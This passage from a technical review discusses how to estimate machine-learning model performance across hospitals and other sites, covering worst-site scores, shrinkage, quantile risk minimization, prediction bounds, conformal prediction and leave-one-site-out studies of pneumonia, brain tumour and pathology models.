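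On the texture images, one method's worst-group accuracy fell from 54.3% with four groups to 4.3% with 64. Taking the lowest score from more groups can explain only part of that drop, because the network also had to choose among eight subjects instead of two. On the bird images, worst-group accuracy was 84.2% with four groups, 93.5% with 16 and 84.2% with 64.

Mussard and colleagues also found the worst-group score too unstable for choosing a model's settings. With 64 groups, they got better final worst-group accuracy on five of six datasets when they chose settings by the average score of the three worst groups instead of the score of the single worst. Even choosing by ordinary accuracy worked better than choosing by the worst group on four of the six.

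A worst-group score also depends on whether the worst group is picked before or after averaging. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) picks the worst group separately in each random repetition of the experiment and then averages those groups' scores. The result is always at least as bad as the worst average score of any single group, because a different group can come last each time. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) takes the lowest score among four groups for each personal attribute, such as sex, and averages those minimums over attributes. Both papers call their figures "worst-group".

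A worst-site score also discourages developers from testing at more sites, because adding a site can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a fairness measure should not discourage people from collecting data. A developer can raise the worst-site score by testing fewer hospitals or by merging several into one site. The sepsis study merged the six Emory hospitals, though nothing suggests that raising the score was the reason.

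### How small sites produce bad scores by chance

Suppose a model has the same true accuracy, 0.85, at each of 20 hospitals, and each hospital tests 100 patients. The standard error of each score is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 0.036. The lowest of 20 scores is on average nearly two standard errors below the mean, so the expected worst-site score is about 0.78. The best hospital would typically score about 0.91. A reader could easily look for differences between the hospitals to explain this 13-point gap, even though it is due to chance. With 1,000 patients per hospital, the expected worst-site score would be 0.83.

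Some site always has the lowest score, even when no site is really worse than the others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) makes a similar point about the ImageNetBG benchmark, where accuracy varied so little between groups that there was no real worst group.

Even when hospitals differ, the lowest score tends to be below that hospital's true accuracy. If tau were 0.05 in the example with 100 patients per hospital, the lowest of the 20 scores would average about 0.74, while the true accuracy of the hospital with that score would average about 0.77. A hospital comes last partly because the model does worse there and partly through bad luck, which would not carry over to a second test.

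Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the same problem affects many summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. Every summary they tested in simulations exaggerated the true differences. They recommend using the variance between groups minus the average sampling variance, the same calculation that gave tau-squared for the six invented hospitals.

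They also found that the bootstrap, a popular way of calculating confidence intervals, can fail badly here. It repeatedly redraws patients at random from the data and recalculates the summary each time. Each redraw adds a new round of sampling error to the error already in the data. In one simulation with unequal groups, 95% intervals for the variance contained the true value only 10% of the time. Subtracting sampling error once raised this to 60%, and subtracting it for both rounds raised it to 93%.

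*Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators for the Measurement of Labor Market Fairness* (2022) suggests estimating the worst score by using one part of the data to identify the lowest group and another part to measure it. For the 20 identical hospitals, this would give the correct score of 0.85 on average. When hospitals differ, the estimate tends to be slightly too high, because the hospital that scores lowest in the first part of the data sometimes isn't really the worst.

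Himmelreich and colleagues propose a range instead. Their "optimist" accepts a minimum accuracy unless the data show that some group falls below it, while the "pessimist" accepts it only if the data show that every group exceeds it. For the six invented hospitals, the optimist would accept a minimum of up to about 0.78 and the pessimist up to about 0.62. Both limits come from Hospital F.

Himmelreich and colleagues do not correct for testing many groups. This matters to anyone who expects the next site to do better than the worst one, because the worst site may have failed by chance. If 20 hospitals all had a true accuracy exactly at the required level, and each was tested independently with a 5% chance of a false failure, the chance that at least one would appear to fail would be about 64%.

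Researchers can also exclude small sites. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing performance in subgroups, lets users set a minimum group size. Excluding small sites removes much of the noise, but a minimum of 200 patients would remove Hospital F, the only one of the six hospitals where the model clearly failed.

### Shrinkage and the CRASH trial

Shrinkage uses the small sites without taking their scores at face value. It pulls each site's score towards the mean, and pulls harder when the score is imprecise:

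shrunken score = mean + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (observed score − mean)

where σ² is the site's sampling variance. A site with a huge number of patients keeps its own score, and a site with very few gets a figure close to the mean.

With the tau-squared of 0.283 estimated earlier, shrinkage leaves Hospital F at 86% of its original distance from the mean on the logit scale. Its estimated accuracy rises only from 0.70 to 0.73, because the hospitals differ a lot and 100 patients are enough to show that F is low. With 20 patients and the same tau-squared, the estimate would have risen to 0.79.

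van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, applied a version of this idea to data from CRASH, a large trial of steroids for head injury. They built a model that predicts death within six months from age, movement responses and the reaction of the pupils. The data came from 1,716 patients at 19 European centres, an average of only 90 per centre.

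Van Klaveren and colleagues estimated how strongly the model's predictions were related to deaths at each centre, and shrank those estimates rather than the AUROCs themselves. They then calculated the AUROC each centre would have if its shrunken estimates were correct. These AUROCs varied less between centres than the raw ones and had narrower confidence intervals. The same happened at 36 centres outside Europe.

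The true AUROC at a real centre is unknown, so van Klaveren and colleagues used simulations to test whether the shrunken AUROCs were more accurate. They simulated 40 centres with 200 patients each and true AUROCs between 0.664 and 0.803. The typical error (the root mean squared error, averaged over centres) was 0.047 for the raw AUROCs and 0.028 for the shrunken ones.

However, shrinkage did not help at the worst centre. The shrunken AUROC was too high by 0.051 on average, and its typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.055 for the raw AUROC. Shrinkage is based on the assumption that an extreme score is partly luck, which improves accuracy overall but makes the estimate too high for a centre where performance really is unusually poor.

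Better information about a site can reduce this problem. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) estimate performance in small groups of patients by also using data from groups that share a characteristic, such as age. Their test data of 5,000 diabetes patients included 620 women over 80, of whom only six were Hispanic. Their estimates were more accurate than raw group scores and sometimes more accurate than simple shrinkage towards a common value. Estimates for one hospital might similarly use data from others of the same type.

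Shrinkage improves the estimates for tested hospitals, but it adds little to a forecast for an untested one. With no patients from the new hospital, the formula gives it the mean. The shrunken scores also vary less than the true ones, so the lowest of them would understate how bad a hospital can be.

### The case for looking at the worst site

People who prefer worst-case scores can reply that a prediction interval assumes that sites are exchangeable and usually that performance across them is normally distributed, and few studies can check these assumptions. The worst-site score describes what happened at the tested sites without either assumption. If a developer says that a model works everywhere, one well-measured failure refutes the claim.

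That is a good argument for reporting the worst-site score, but it doesn't make the score a forecast. Any inference from the tested sites to a new one requires an assumption about how they are related. The 1/(K + 1) rule requires exchangeability, though not a normal distribution.

The worst score also has the advantage of belonging to a particular site, which researchers can investigate. Tau shows how much sites vary, but not why. In REVELIO, the driving data came from a separate study, with mostly different participants and a different recording period, so the collapse might have had little to do with driving. Oppelt and colleagues could check this because both studies included the memory test.

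They trained networks on the gaming study and tested them on the driving study. Compared with networks trained within the driving study, these networks had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on the memory test and about 0.45 lower on driving. They concluded that the change of study explained only about a fifth of the drop in AUROC on driving.

The useful signals also differed between tasks. Pupil size predicted demand well in the memory test and the games but poorly in driving, where eye movement worked much better. This may partly explain the collapse, although Oppelt and colleagues did not test it directly.

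Knowing why a site did badly can be more useful to the next site than the score. If Hospital F did badly because of an old scanner, a hospital with the same scanner should expect a result closer to F's 0.70 than to the average of 0.85. A hospital with a newer scanner could give F's result much less weight.

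## Can a quantile over sites replace both the average and the worst case?

A quantile over sites is a compromise between the average and the worst-site score. The 10th percentile, for example, is the performance that 90% of sites reach or exceed. Unlike the worst-site score, it doesn't tend to fall as researchers add sites, and unlike the average, it describes the sites where a model does badly. WILDS scores its Amazon dataset this way. A quantile can't replace the average, but with enough sites it is a better forecast than the worst-site score. Few studies have enough sites to estimate it well.

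### Training a model for a quantile

In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), Eastwood, Robey and colleagues proposed the machine-learning method closest to a prediction interval. They argue that models trained for the average can do badly at many sites, while models trained for the worst case give up too much performance to guard against an unlikely outcome. Like the random-effects model in clinical statistics, their method treats the training and test sites as random draws from one population.

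A model's risk at a site is its expected loss there, so a higher risk is worse. Drawing a site at random also draws a risk, which gives every model a distribution of risks. The α-quantile (alpha-quantile) of this distribution is

the smallest *t* such that P(risk at a random site ≤ *t*) ≥ α

With α = 0.9, nine sites in ten have a risk of *t* or less, so *t* corresponds to the 10th percentile of performance. With α = 0.5 the quantile is the median, and with α = 1 it is the worst case. Quantile Risk Minimization (QRM) means choosing the model with the lowest α-quantile of risk.

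In practice, the algorithm calculates the model's average loss at each training site, fits a distribution to those losses, finds its α-quantile and adjusts the model to lower it. It repeats these steps many times. If the fitted distribution is normal and α is 0.9, the algorithm minimises

mean loss over sites + 1.28 × standard deviation over sites

A clinical statistician could estimate a quantile in almost the same way, using tau as the standard deviation. The standard deviation here is somewhat larger than tau because it includes sampling error.

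### How smoothing allows for risks not yet seen

A quantile read directly from the list of training losses can never exceed the largest loss. Eastwood and colleagues therefore usually smooth the distribution by replacing each observed loss with a small bell curve centred on it and averaging the curves. The curve around the largest loss extends beyond it, so the smoothed distribution gives some probability to sites worse than any in the training data.

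With the error rate as the loss, the six invented hospitals range from 0.08 at A to 0.30 at F, with a standard deviation of 0.079. One of the rules that Eastwood and colleagues use sets the width of each bell curve at (4/(3 × number of sites))^0.2 times the standard deviation, which is 0.058 here. The 0.9 quantile of the smoothed distribution is an error rate of 0.29, or an accuracy of 0.71. Under the smoothed distribution, a new hospital has a 9% chance of doing worse than F, compared with zero under the raw list and 14% under the 1/(K + 1) rule.

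Further into the tail, the estimated accuracy depends on the choice of width. At α = 0.99, the rule above gives 0.61, and another rule that Eastwood and colleagues use gives about 0.66. Data from six hospitals provide almost no evidence about which is closer to the truth.

### What the generalization bound requires

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the data grow. With high probability, the true quantile at level α − ε₂ exceeds the estimated quantile at level α by at most ε₁, simultaneously for every model under consideration. ε₁ shrinks to zero as the number of cases per site grows. ε₂ does so as the number of sites grows, and adding patients at the same hospitals can't reduce it.

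The full version of the theorem shows how many sites this could take. Apart from errors within sites, the chance that the bound fails is at most

8 × C × exp(−K × ε₂²/64)

where K is the number of sites and C, which is at least 1, grows with the variety of models under consideration. Suppose we want 95% confidence that an estimated 0.9 quantile is at least as high as the true 0.85 quantile. Even with C at its minimum, that takes about 130,000 sites. With a few hundred sites the bound guarantees nothing.

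Bounds that cover every possible model are usually very loose. Even for one fixed model, estimating the whole distribution to within five percentage points takes about 740 sites under a standard inequality that Eastwood and colleagues use in their proof. They acknowledge that their bound is tight only with many sites. With only a few, they say, α still controls how cautious the model is but is harder to interpret precisely.

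In a simulation by Eastwood and colleagues with 1,000 sites and 200,000 cases at each, the model trained for a given quantile had the lowest risk at that quantile, and the estimates became less accurate with fewer sites. Another experiment, with only two training sites, used handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue at the test site. After a period of standard training, QRM classified 71.4% of the test site's digits correctly, compared with 27.9% for standard training alone. But the values of α ranged from 1 − e^−100 to 1 − e^−1000, too close to 1 to interpret as a probability of success at a new site. Eastwood and colleagues also chose the settings based on performance at the test site, as earlier studies of this dataset had done.

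### Results at 48 new cameras

The paper's best test on real data uses the iWildCam photos from WILDS, with 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing. The table gives the distribution of risk over the test cameras. Group DRO trains for the worst group.

| Training method | Mean | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
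| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| QRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| QRM, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| QRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| QRM, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| QRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

These risks are average losses, which can't be converted into accuracies. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for classification, a model that gave all 182 species equal probability would have a risk of 5.20. Compared with that, standard training did reasonably well at the median camera and about as badly as guessing at the worst one.

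The mean of 1.31 for standard training describes neither of these cameras, so the full row is much more informative than the average. Group DRO trains for the worst case but did worse on it than standard training, with a higher maximum.

QRM with α = 0.90 had the lowest 90th percentile, and QRM with α = 0.99 had the lowest 99th percentile and maximum. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that training for a quantile tends to improve that quantile. The lower values of α don't fit this pattern. The model trained for the 75th percentile did worse at that percentile than the one trained for the 90th, and the model trained for the 25th percentile did worse than standard training at nearly every point in the distribution.

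More surprisingly, QRM with α = 0.90 also had the lowest mean. In theory, standard training should do best on average, and QRM should give up some average performance for a better tail. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to be representative, or that the test cameras are not random draws from the same population as the training cameras, since WILDS test sites tend to be harder than its training sites. If the second explanation is right, α = 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of success at these cameras.

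The 90th percentile is also imprecise. With 48 cameras, a 95% confidence interval that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution runs from the 39th-lowest risk to the highest. For standard training, the lower end is between 2.25 and 2.73 and the upper end is 5.25. For QRM with α = 0.90, the lower end is between 1.26 and 1.81 and the upper end is 4.48. Both models were tested on the same cameras, so the comparison between them is more reliable than these overlapping ranges suggest. However, the paper's table doesn't show how much the results vary by chance between training runs.

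### What a quantile leaves out

The second real dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, treats families of similar molecules as sites. It has 44,930 training families and 43,793 test families, with an average of 3.6 molecules per family.

| Training method | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| QRM, α = 0.90 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
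| QRM, α = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

Here the trade-off is as expected. Standard training has the lowest mean, and QRM with α = 0.99 cuts the maximum by more than half. But the maximum is the risk for one family out of 43,793, and may come from only a few molecules. The dataset has enough families to estimate a quantile of the *measured* risks very precisely, but so few molecules per family that much of the spread in these rows could be sampling error, so it can't show how much the true risks differ.

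The table also shows that a quantile provides little information about the sites beyond it. A reader could not infer the maximums of 16.04 and 7.16 from the 90th percentiles of 0.13 and 0.11. Similarly, a hospital that knew only that the 10th percentile of accuracy was 0.80 would not know whether the lowest tenth of hospitals had accuracies of 0.79 or 0.30.

A quantile also does not show how well a model does at most sites. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.81 at every hospital, while another has 0.95 at four fifths of hospitals and 0.80 at the rest. The first model has the higher 10th percentile, 0.81 compared with 0.80. But if the hospitals are equally large, the second model is wrong in 8% of cases overall and the first in 19%. A health service choosing one model for all its hospitals would need the average to see this difference.

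For these reasons, the paper's recommendation to report the whole distribution of performance over test sites may be its most useful part. Eastwood and colleagues say that medical applications could specify in advance which quantile matters. They also say that tails can't be compared meaningfully on DomainBed, where each dataset has only a few sites. They instead reported averages over the five datasets they used, which were 64.1% for QRM, 63.3% for standard training and 64.6% for CORAL.

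### Random hospitals and a later objection

QRM's α is a probability of success only if future sites are random draws from the population that supplied the training sites. Eastwood and colleagues say this is rarely true, because hospitals share funders and service providers, among other things. They suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data with the desired α, then deploying the model to all US hospitals.

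A random sample of hospitals would be much better than the convenience samples in most studies, but it would not make α exact. Suppose researchers tested a finished model at 100 new, randomly chosen hospitals and used the tenth-lowest accuracy as the 10th percentile. Even if they measured each hospital's accuracy exactly, the share of all hospitals below that value could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%. Accuracies at the training hospitals would be a worse guide because the model was fitted to their data.

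In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) object that QRM still requires a single answer for each case. If the relationship between symptoms and disease differs between hospitals, there may be no single answer that is right at all of them. They propose letting the model give a short list of possible diagnoses, and they try to minimise the share of sites where the list misses some diagnosis too often, which is the same as the probability of deployment failure.

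Tsibulsky and colleagues also show that a low failure rate is hard to guarantee. If sites can differ in any way, no number of training sites is enough for a guarantee that covers every model, even for linear models with two or more inputs. A guarantee is possible if each diagnosis has normally distributed inputs whose pattern of correlations is the same at every site. The number of sites needed then grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many sites.

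### Two versions of a 10th percentile for six hospitals

Clinical statisticians can calculate a 10th percentile from the average and tau, without retraining anything. For the six invented hospitals, the average logit is 1.825 and tau is 0.532. The plug-in estimate treats both as exactly right:

1.825 − 1.282 × 0.532 = 1.143, an accuracy of 0.76

A one-sided 90% prediction bound allows for having tested only six hospitals. It uses a multiplier from the *t* distribution, 1.533 with K − 2 degrees of freedom, and the larger standard deviation of 0.578, which includes uncertainty about the average:

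1.825 − 1.533 × 0.578 = 0.939, an accuracy of 0.72

With K − 1 degrees of freedom, the prediction bound is 0.73. A buyer whose minimum acceptable accuracy is 0.75 would accept the model using the plug-in estimate but reject it using the prediction bound. The bound is the better choice here because, if logits are normally distributed over hospitals and sampling error is negligible, a new hospital will fall below a plug-in 10th percentile estimated from six hospitals about 14% of the time, rather than the intended 10%.

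The gap narrows as sites are added. With the same average and spread, the prediction bound would be 0.75 for 20 hospitals and almost the same as the plug-in estimate for 50.

Like the two-sided interval, the prediction bound can still be too optimistic when there are few sites. In one set of simulations by Nagashima and colleagues, with 3 to 25 studies, the standard 95% interval contained the new study's true result only about 90% of the time.

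The prediction bound also applies to a single new hospital. A health service might want to be 95% confident that at least 90% of its hospitals will exceed some accuracy, which calls for a tolerance bound. For six normally distributed values, this bound is 3.006 standard deviations below the mean. The observed logits have a standard deviation of 0.553, which puts the bound at an accuracy of 0.54. The same six hospitals therefore give 0.76, 0.72 or 0.54, depending on how much of the uncertainty the figure has to cover.

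### Bounds that don't assume a normal distribution

All three figures depend on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, and six hospitals are too few to confirm it. The alternative is to use only the ranking of the scores. By the 1/(K + 1) rule, the next site will score at least as high as the worst of K sites with probability K/(K + 1), which doesn't reach 95% until K is 19.

We need more data to be confident about the population of sites. The lowest score is at or below the true 10th percentile unless all K sites come from the better 90%, which has probability 0.9^K. The table ignores sampling error.

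| Statement about the lowest of K scores | Sites needed |
|---|---|
| The next site has a 90% chance of exceeding it | 9 |
| The next site has a 95% chance of exceeding it | 19 |
| The next site has a 99% chance of exceeding it | 99 |
| We are 95% confident that at least 90% of sites exceed it | 29 |
| We are 95% confident that at least 95% of sites exceed it | 59 |

With six hospitals, Hospital F's 0.70 is an 86% lower bound, and the only 95% lower bound that doesn't assume a shape for the distribution is zero. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) derives a similar rule for intervals in a new cohort, under which the interval is the whole real line when there are too few cohorts. For the same six hospitals, the normal model gives a 95% lower bound of 0.64, and the entire increase from zero comes from the assumed shape.

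### Forecast intervals for a model that is retrained

These rules apply to a finished model tested at sites that played no part in its training. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, extend them to the case where the same sites have to supply both training and test data. They train a model on *r* of the K sites, test it on each of the others, repeat this for every possible choice of training sites, and pool all the errors. The error at a new site is then below the *q*-quantile of the pooled errors with probability at least

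*q* × (K − *r*)/(K + 1)

With *r* = 1, each error belongs to a pair of sites, one for training and one for testing. If we add the new site to the K observed ones, a fraction (K − 1)/(K + 1) of all possible pairs don't include it. At least a share *q* of those observed pairs have errors at or below the quantile. In the worst case, every pair with the new site has a larger error. Since the sites are exchangeable, the pair we care about is equally likely to be any of the possible pairs.

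For a finished model, *r* is zero, and as *q* approaches 1 the formula again becomes K/(K + 1). Using more sites for training weakens the guarantee. If researchers train on five of six hospitals, the guaranteed probability is at most 1/7. The true probability is likely far higher, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Andrews and colleagues used their method to compare predictions of the sum of money that a person considers as good as a given gamble. Their sites were 44 groups of experimental subjects. When predictions stayed within a single group, two machine-learning methods each had lower errors than two standard economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The error of cumulative prospect theory, the better of the economic models, was on average 1.06 times that of a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

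They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. To allow for groups that are hard to predict, they divided each error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted to the target group. The forecast interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. So the random forest, which did slightly better within groups, could do much worse than cumulative prospect theory in a new group.

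These intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the pooled errors, but the guaranteed coverage is only 81%, even with 44 sites. Thirty of the 44 groups also come from one study, so they may not be exchangeable with the rest. Andrews and colleagues got similar results when they treated each of the 14 source papers as a site. When they used only the 30 groups from that one study, nearly all of which had valued the same 27 gambles, the intervals for the raw errors were indistinguishable. The random forest's poor results seem to come from gambles unlike those in its training data.

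Andrews and colleagues also relax the assumption that the new site comes from the same population. If any kind of site could be anywhere from half to twice as common among future sites as among the tested ones, the guarantee for a finished model's worst score falls from K/(K + 1) to K/(K + 4). A 95% lower bound then needs 76 sites instead of 19.

### Conformal prediction for whole sites

Conformal prediction uses the same ranking idea to put a range around each prediction. The ordinary version assumes that cases are exchangeable, which fails when cases from one site resemble each other. In the steel-strength predictions in *SteelAgent* (2026), ranges designed to contain 90% of true values contained 91.0% when the test cases were a random sample, but 83.1% when whole groups of steel grades were new.

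Hierarchical conformal prediction assumes instead that sites are exchangeable and that cases are exchangeable within each site. It guarantees coverage for one case from a new site, averaged over the sites that might come next. This average can hide a failing site. A method with 99% coverage at nine out of ten hospitals and 9% at the tenth would have 90% coverage overall.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) offers a stronger guarantee. For example, there is at least a 90% probability, over sites, that the ranges will contain at least 95% of the true values at a new site. The method finds the margin of error that would cover 95% of cases at each calibration site, then takes a high quantile of those margins over the sites.

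They tested it on electrodes that measure dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, treating each electrode as a site. With five of the 15 electrodes used for training, they had to let the method fail at a third of new electrodes. When they asked for a lower failure rate, the range was 0 to 2,000, which covers every value in the data. Without further assumptions, five sites can't support a guarantee for more than 5/6 of new sites, no matter how many measurements each site supplies. Each electrode here supplied about 20,000.

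More sites help, but one unusual site can still make the ranges very wide everywhere. To reduce this problem, Duchi and colleagues use a few labelled cases from the new site to judge whether it is unusual, and widen the ranges mainly when it is. Their guarantee still holds on average over possible sites, and they prove that no method can give a useful guarantee for every site without further assumptions.

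In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) also use early cases from the new site. The older hierarchical method has to discard these cases, and it gives very wide ranges when there are few sites. To guarantee 90% coverage with ten calibration sites, it has to use the 99th percentile of the observed errors. With fewer than nine sites, it can't give a finite range. In the new method, half of the local cases help adjust the predictions to the site, and the other half join the errors that determine the width of the range. A hospital with too few labelled patients to set reliable ranges from its own data can therefore combine that data with results from elsewhere.

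## What has leave-one-hospital-out testing found?

Most of the bounds in the last section assume a finished model and a set of sites that were not used to train it. Developers rarely have such a set, because they want to train on every hospital that gives them data. Leave-one-hospital-out testing lets them do that and still get a score for each hospital.

### One recipe, several models

Developers with data from several hospitals train a model on data from all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. Clinical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. The 14 refits of the brain haemorrhage model, described earlier, are an example.

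Leave-one-hospital-out testing gives one score per hospital, like any multi-site test, but each score comes from a different model. The model that developers finally ship is usually another one, trained on all K hospitals, and has no score from an outside hospital. The procedure therefore tests a training recipe, meaning the choice of inputs, network and settings.

The difference matters most when one hospital is much larger than the rest. For the six invented hospitals, the shipped model would be trained on all 6,200 patients, while the model tested at F would be trained on 6,100 and the one tested at A on 2,200. If the training method needs a lot of data, A's score will be too pessimistic, and part of the spread between hospitals will come from the size of the training sets.

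Scores can also overstate performance at new hospitals when developers try many settings and keep those with the best average held-out score, because the held-out hospitals have then influenced the model.

Testing one fixed model at many outside hospitals avoids both problems, and every score is for the model a buyer would get. But it requires hospitals whose data the developers agree not to train on.

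### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* in 2018, they knew of no earlier study that had checked whether neural networks for X-rays work at outside hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used the Indiana data only for testing, so they completed one of the three possible leave-one-out rounds. They also trained models on a single source. The table gives the AUROCs.

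| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Zech and colleagues report that the model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays fell from a pooled AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources to 0.815 in Indiana. Within NIH and Mount Sinai separately, the same model scored 0.733 and 0.805, so Indiana's score was the highest of the three. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and its confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, so the order means little. Still, these figures show no loss in the model's ability to rank patients within one hospital system.

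The pooled figure is high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. At those rates, about three quarters of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUROC contain X-rays from different sources. The formula given earlier implies that the model ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly. Ranking every X-ray by its source's pneumonia rate alone gives a pooled AUROC of 0.861.

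A network can identify where an X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal marker that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated ward patients from emergency patients without error; the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

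To test whether this does harm, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of those cases that came from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pooled AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
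| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The order in Indiana is the reverse of the pooled order, so anyone who chose a model by pooled AUROC would have picked the worst one for the new hospitals. Each Indiana figure could be off by almost 0.1 either way, but all five models were tested on the same Indiana X-rays, so their ranking is more reliable than the individual figures.

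### Forty-one finished models at 32 institutions

A much larger test used finished models. In the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, models outline a brain tumour and its parts on MRI scans. The main measure is the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with a reference outline approved by experts:

Dice = 2 × (volume inside both outlines) / (volume inside the model's outline + volume inside the reference outline)

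The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, published in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, reports a test in which the organisers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents. The institutions ran the models on 2,625 cases without sharing the scans. Twenty-four of the institutions had supplied no training data.

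The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with about 0.83 for agreement between human experts. The models did worse at several institutions, including 10, 11, 16 and 30, mostly on the tumour core and the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye. Some of the top model's failures were at institutions that had supplied training data.

The best models had similar scores within each of the 32 institutions, but their scores varied much more from one institution to another. For a hospital choosing among these models, which one ranked first matters less than which institution the hospital resembles.

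The reference outlines are a weakness. The organisers inspected 1,201 cases from 16 institutions and excluded the 125 with major errors, but they could not inspect the cases that institutions kept private. Many institutions had also drawn their outlines by correcting the output of older models trained on data from the same series of challenges. A new model may match such an outline partly because it makes the same mistakes as the older model, which would make performance at the new institutions look better than it is.

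The article shows each institution's mean score as a coloured tile and gives the numbers only in a separate data file. *Whole-brain radiomics for clustered federated personalization in brain tumor segmentation* (2023), a smaller experiment with the challenge's public data, prints scores by institution. Its central model was trained on data from all the institutions together, so the scores don't measure performance at unseen institutions. The next table summarises that model's results on 171 test cases from 14 institutions.

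| Summary | Dice score |
|---|---|
| Pooled average | 0.907 |
| Median institution | 0.917 |
| Site average | 0.840 |
| Lowest institution | 0.592 |
| Site average without institutions 12 to 15 | 0.918 |

Two institutions supplied 135 of the 171 cases, so low scores at the smaller institutions barely affect the pooled average. The four lowest scores, from 0.592 to 0.739, come from institutions 12 to 15, which supplied 11 cases in total. According to *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024), a benchmark on the same data, these four supplied only low-grade tumours, while most of the others supplied only high-grade ones. Tumour type is therefore a likely reason for the low scores. A new hospital that treats many low-grade tumours should expect a score closer to those four than to 0.907, though 11 cases are too few to estimate how much closer.

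The same experiment included federated averaging, in which each institution trains a copy of the model locally and a central server averages the copies, giving more weight to institutions with more data. Compared with central training, this lowered the pooled average by only 0.011, but the score at institution 13 fell from 0.625 to 0.491.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The networks in the pneumonia study learned from a few sources. Pathologists now have foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features from tissue images, often from many laboratories. Developers then adapt these models to particular diagnoses. Such varied training might be expected to make a model ignore where a slide came from.

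In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) examined which images each of ten pathology foundation models represents as similar. They compared how far those images share a tissue or cancer type with how far they share a medical centre. Tissue or cancer type outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy from the features of all but one of the models.

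De Jong and colleagues traced errors in cancer type to images of other cancers from the same centre, so the recognisable signature affected the final classifier's diagnoses.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a later study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69), but none was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for each centre still left drops in performance between centres. Researchers can now measure the signature with PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses PathoROB to evaluate ten models after further training meant to weaken the signature.

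In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the one with the five pneumonia training sets, using six foundation models and four cancer datasets with two centres each. They varied how strongly diagnosis was correlated with centre in the training slides, from no correlation to every slide of one class coming from one centre. The test slides never had this correlation, so a model that relied on the centre would make more errors.

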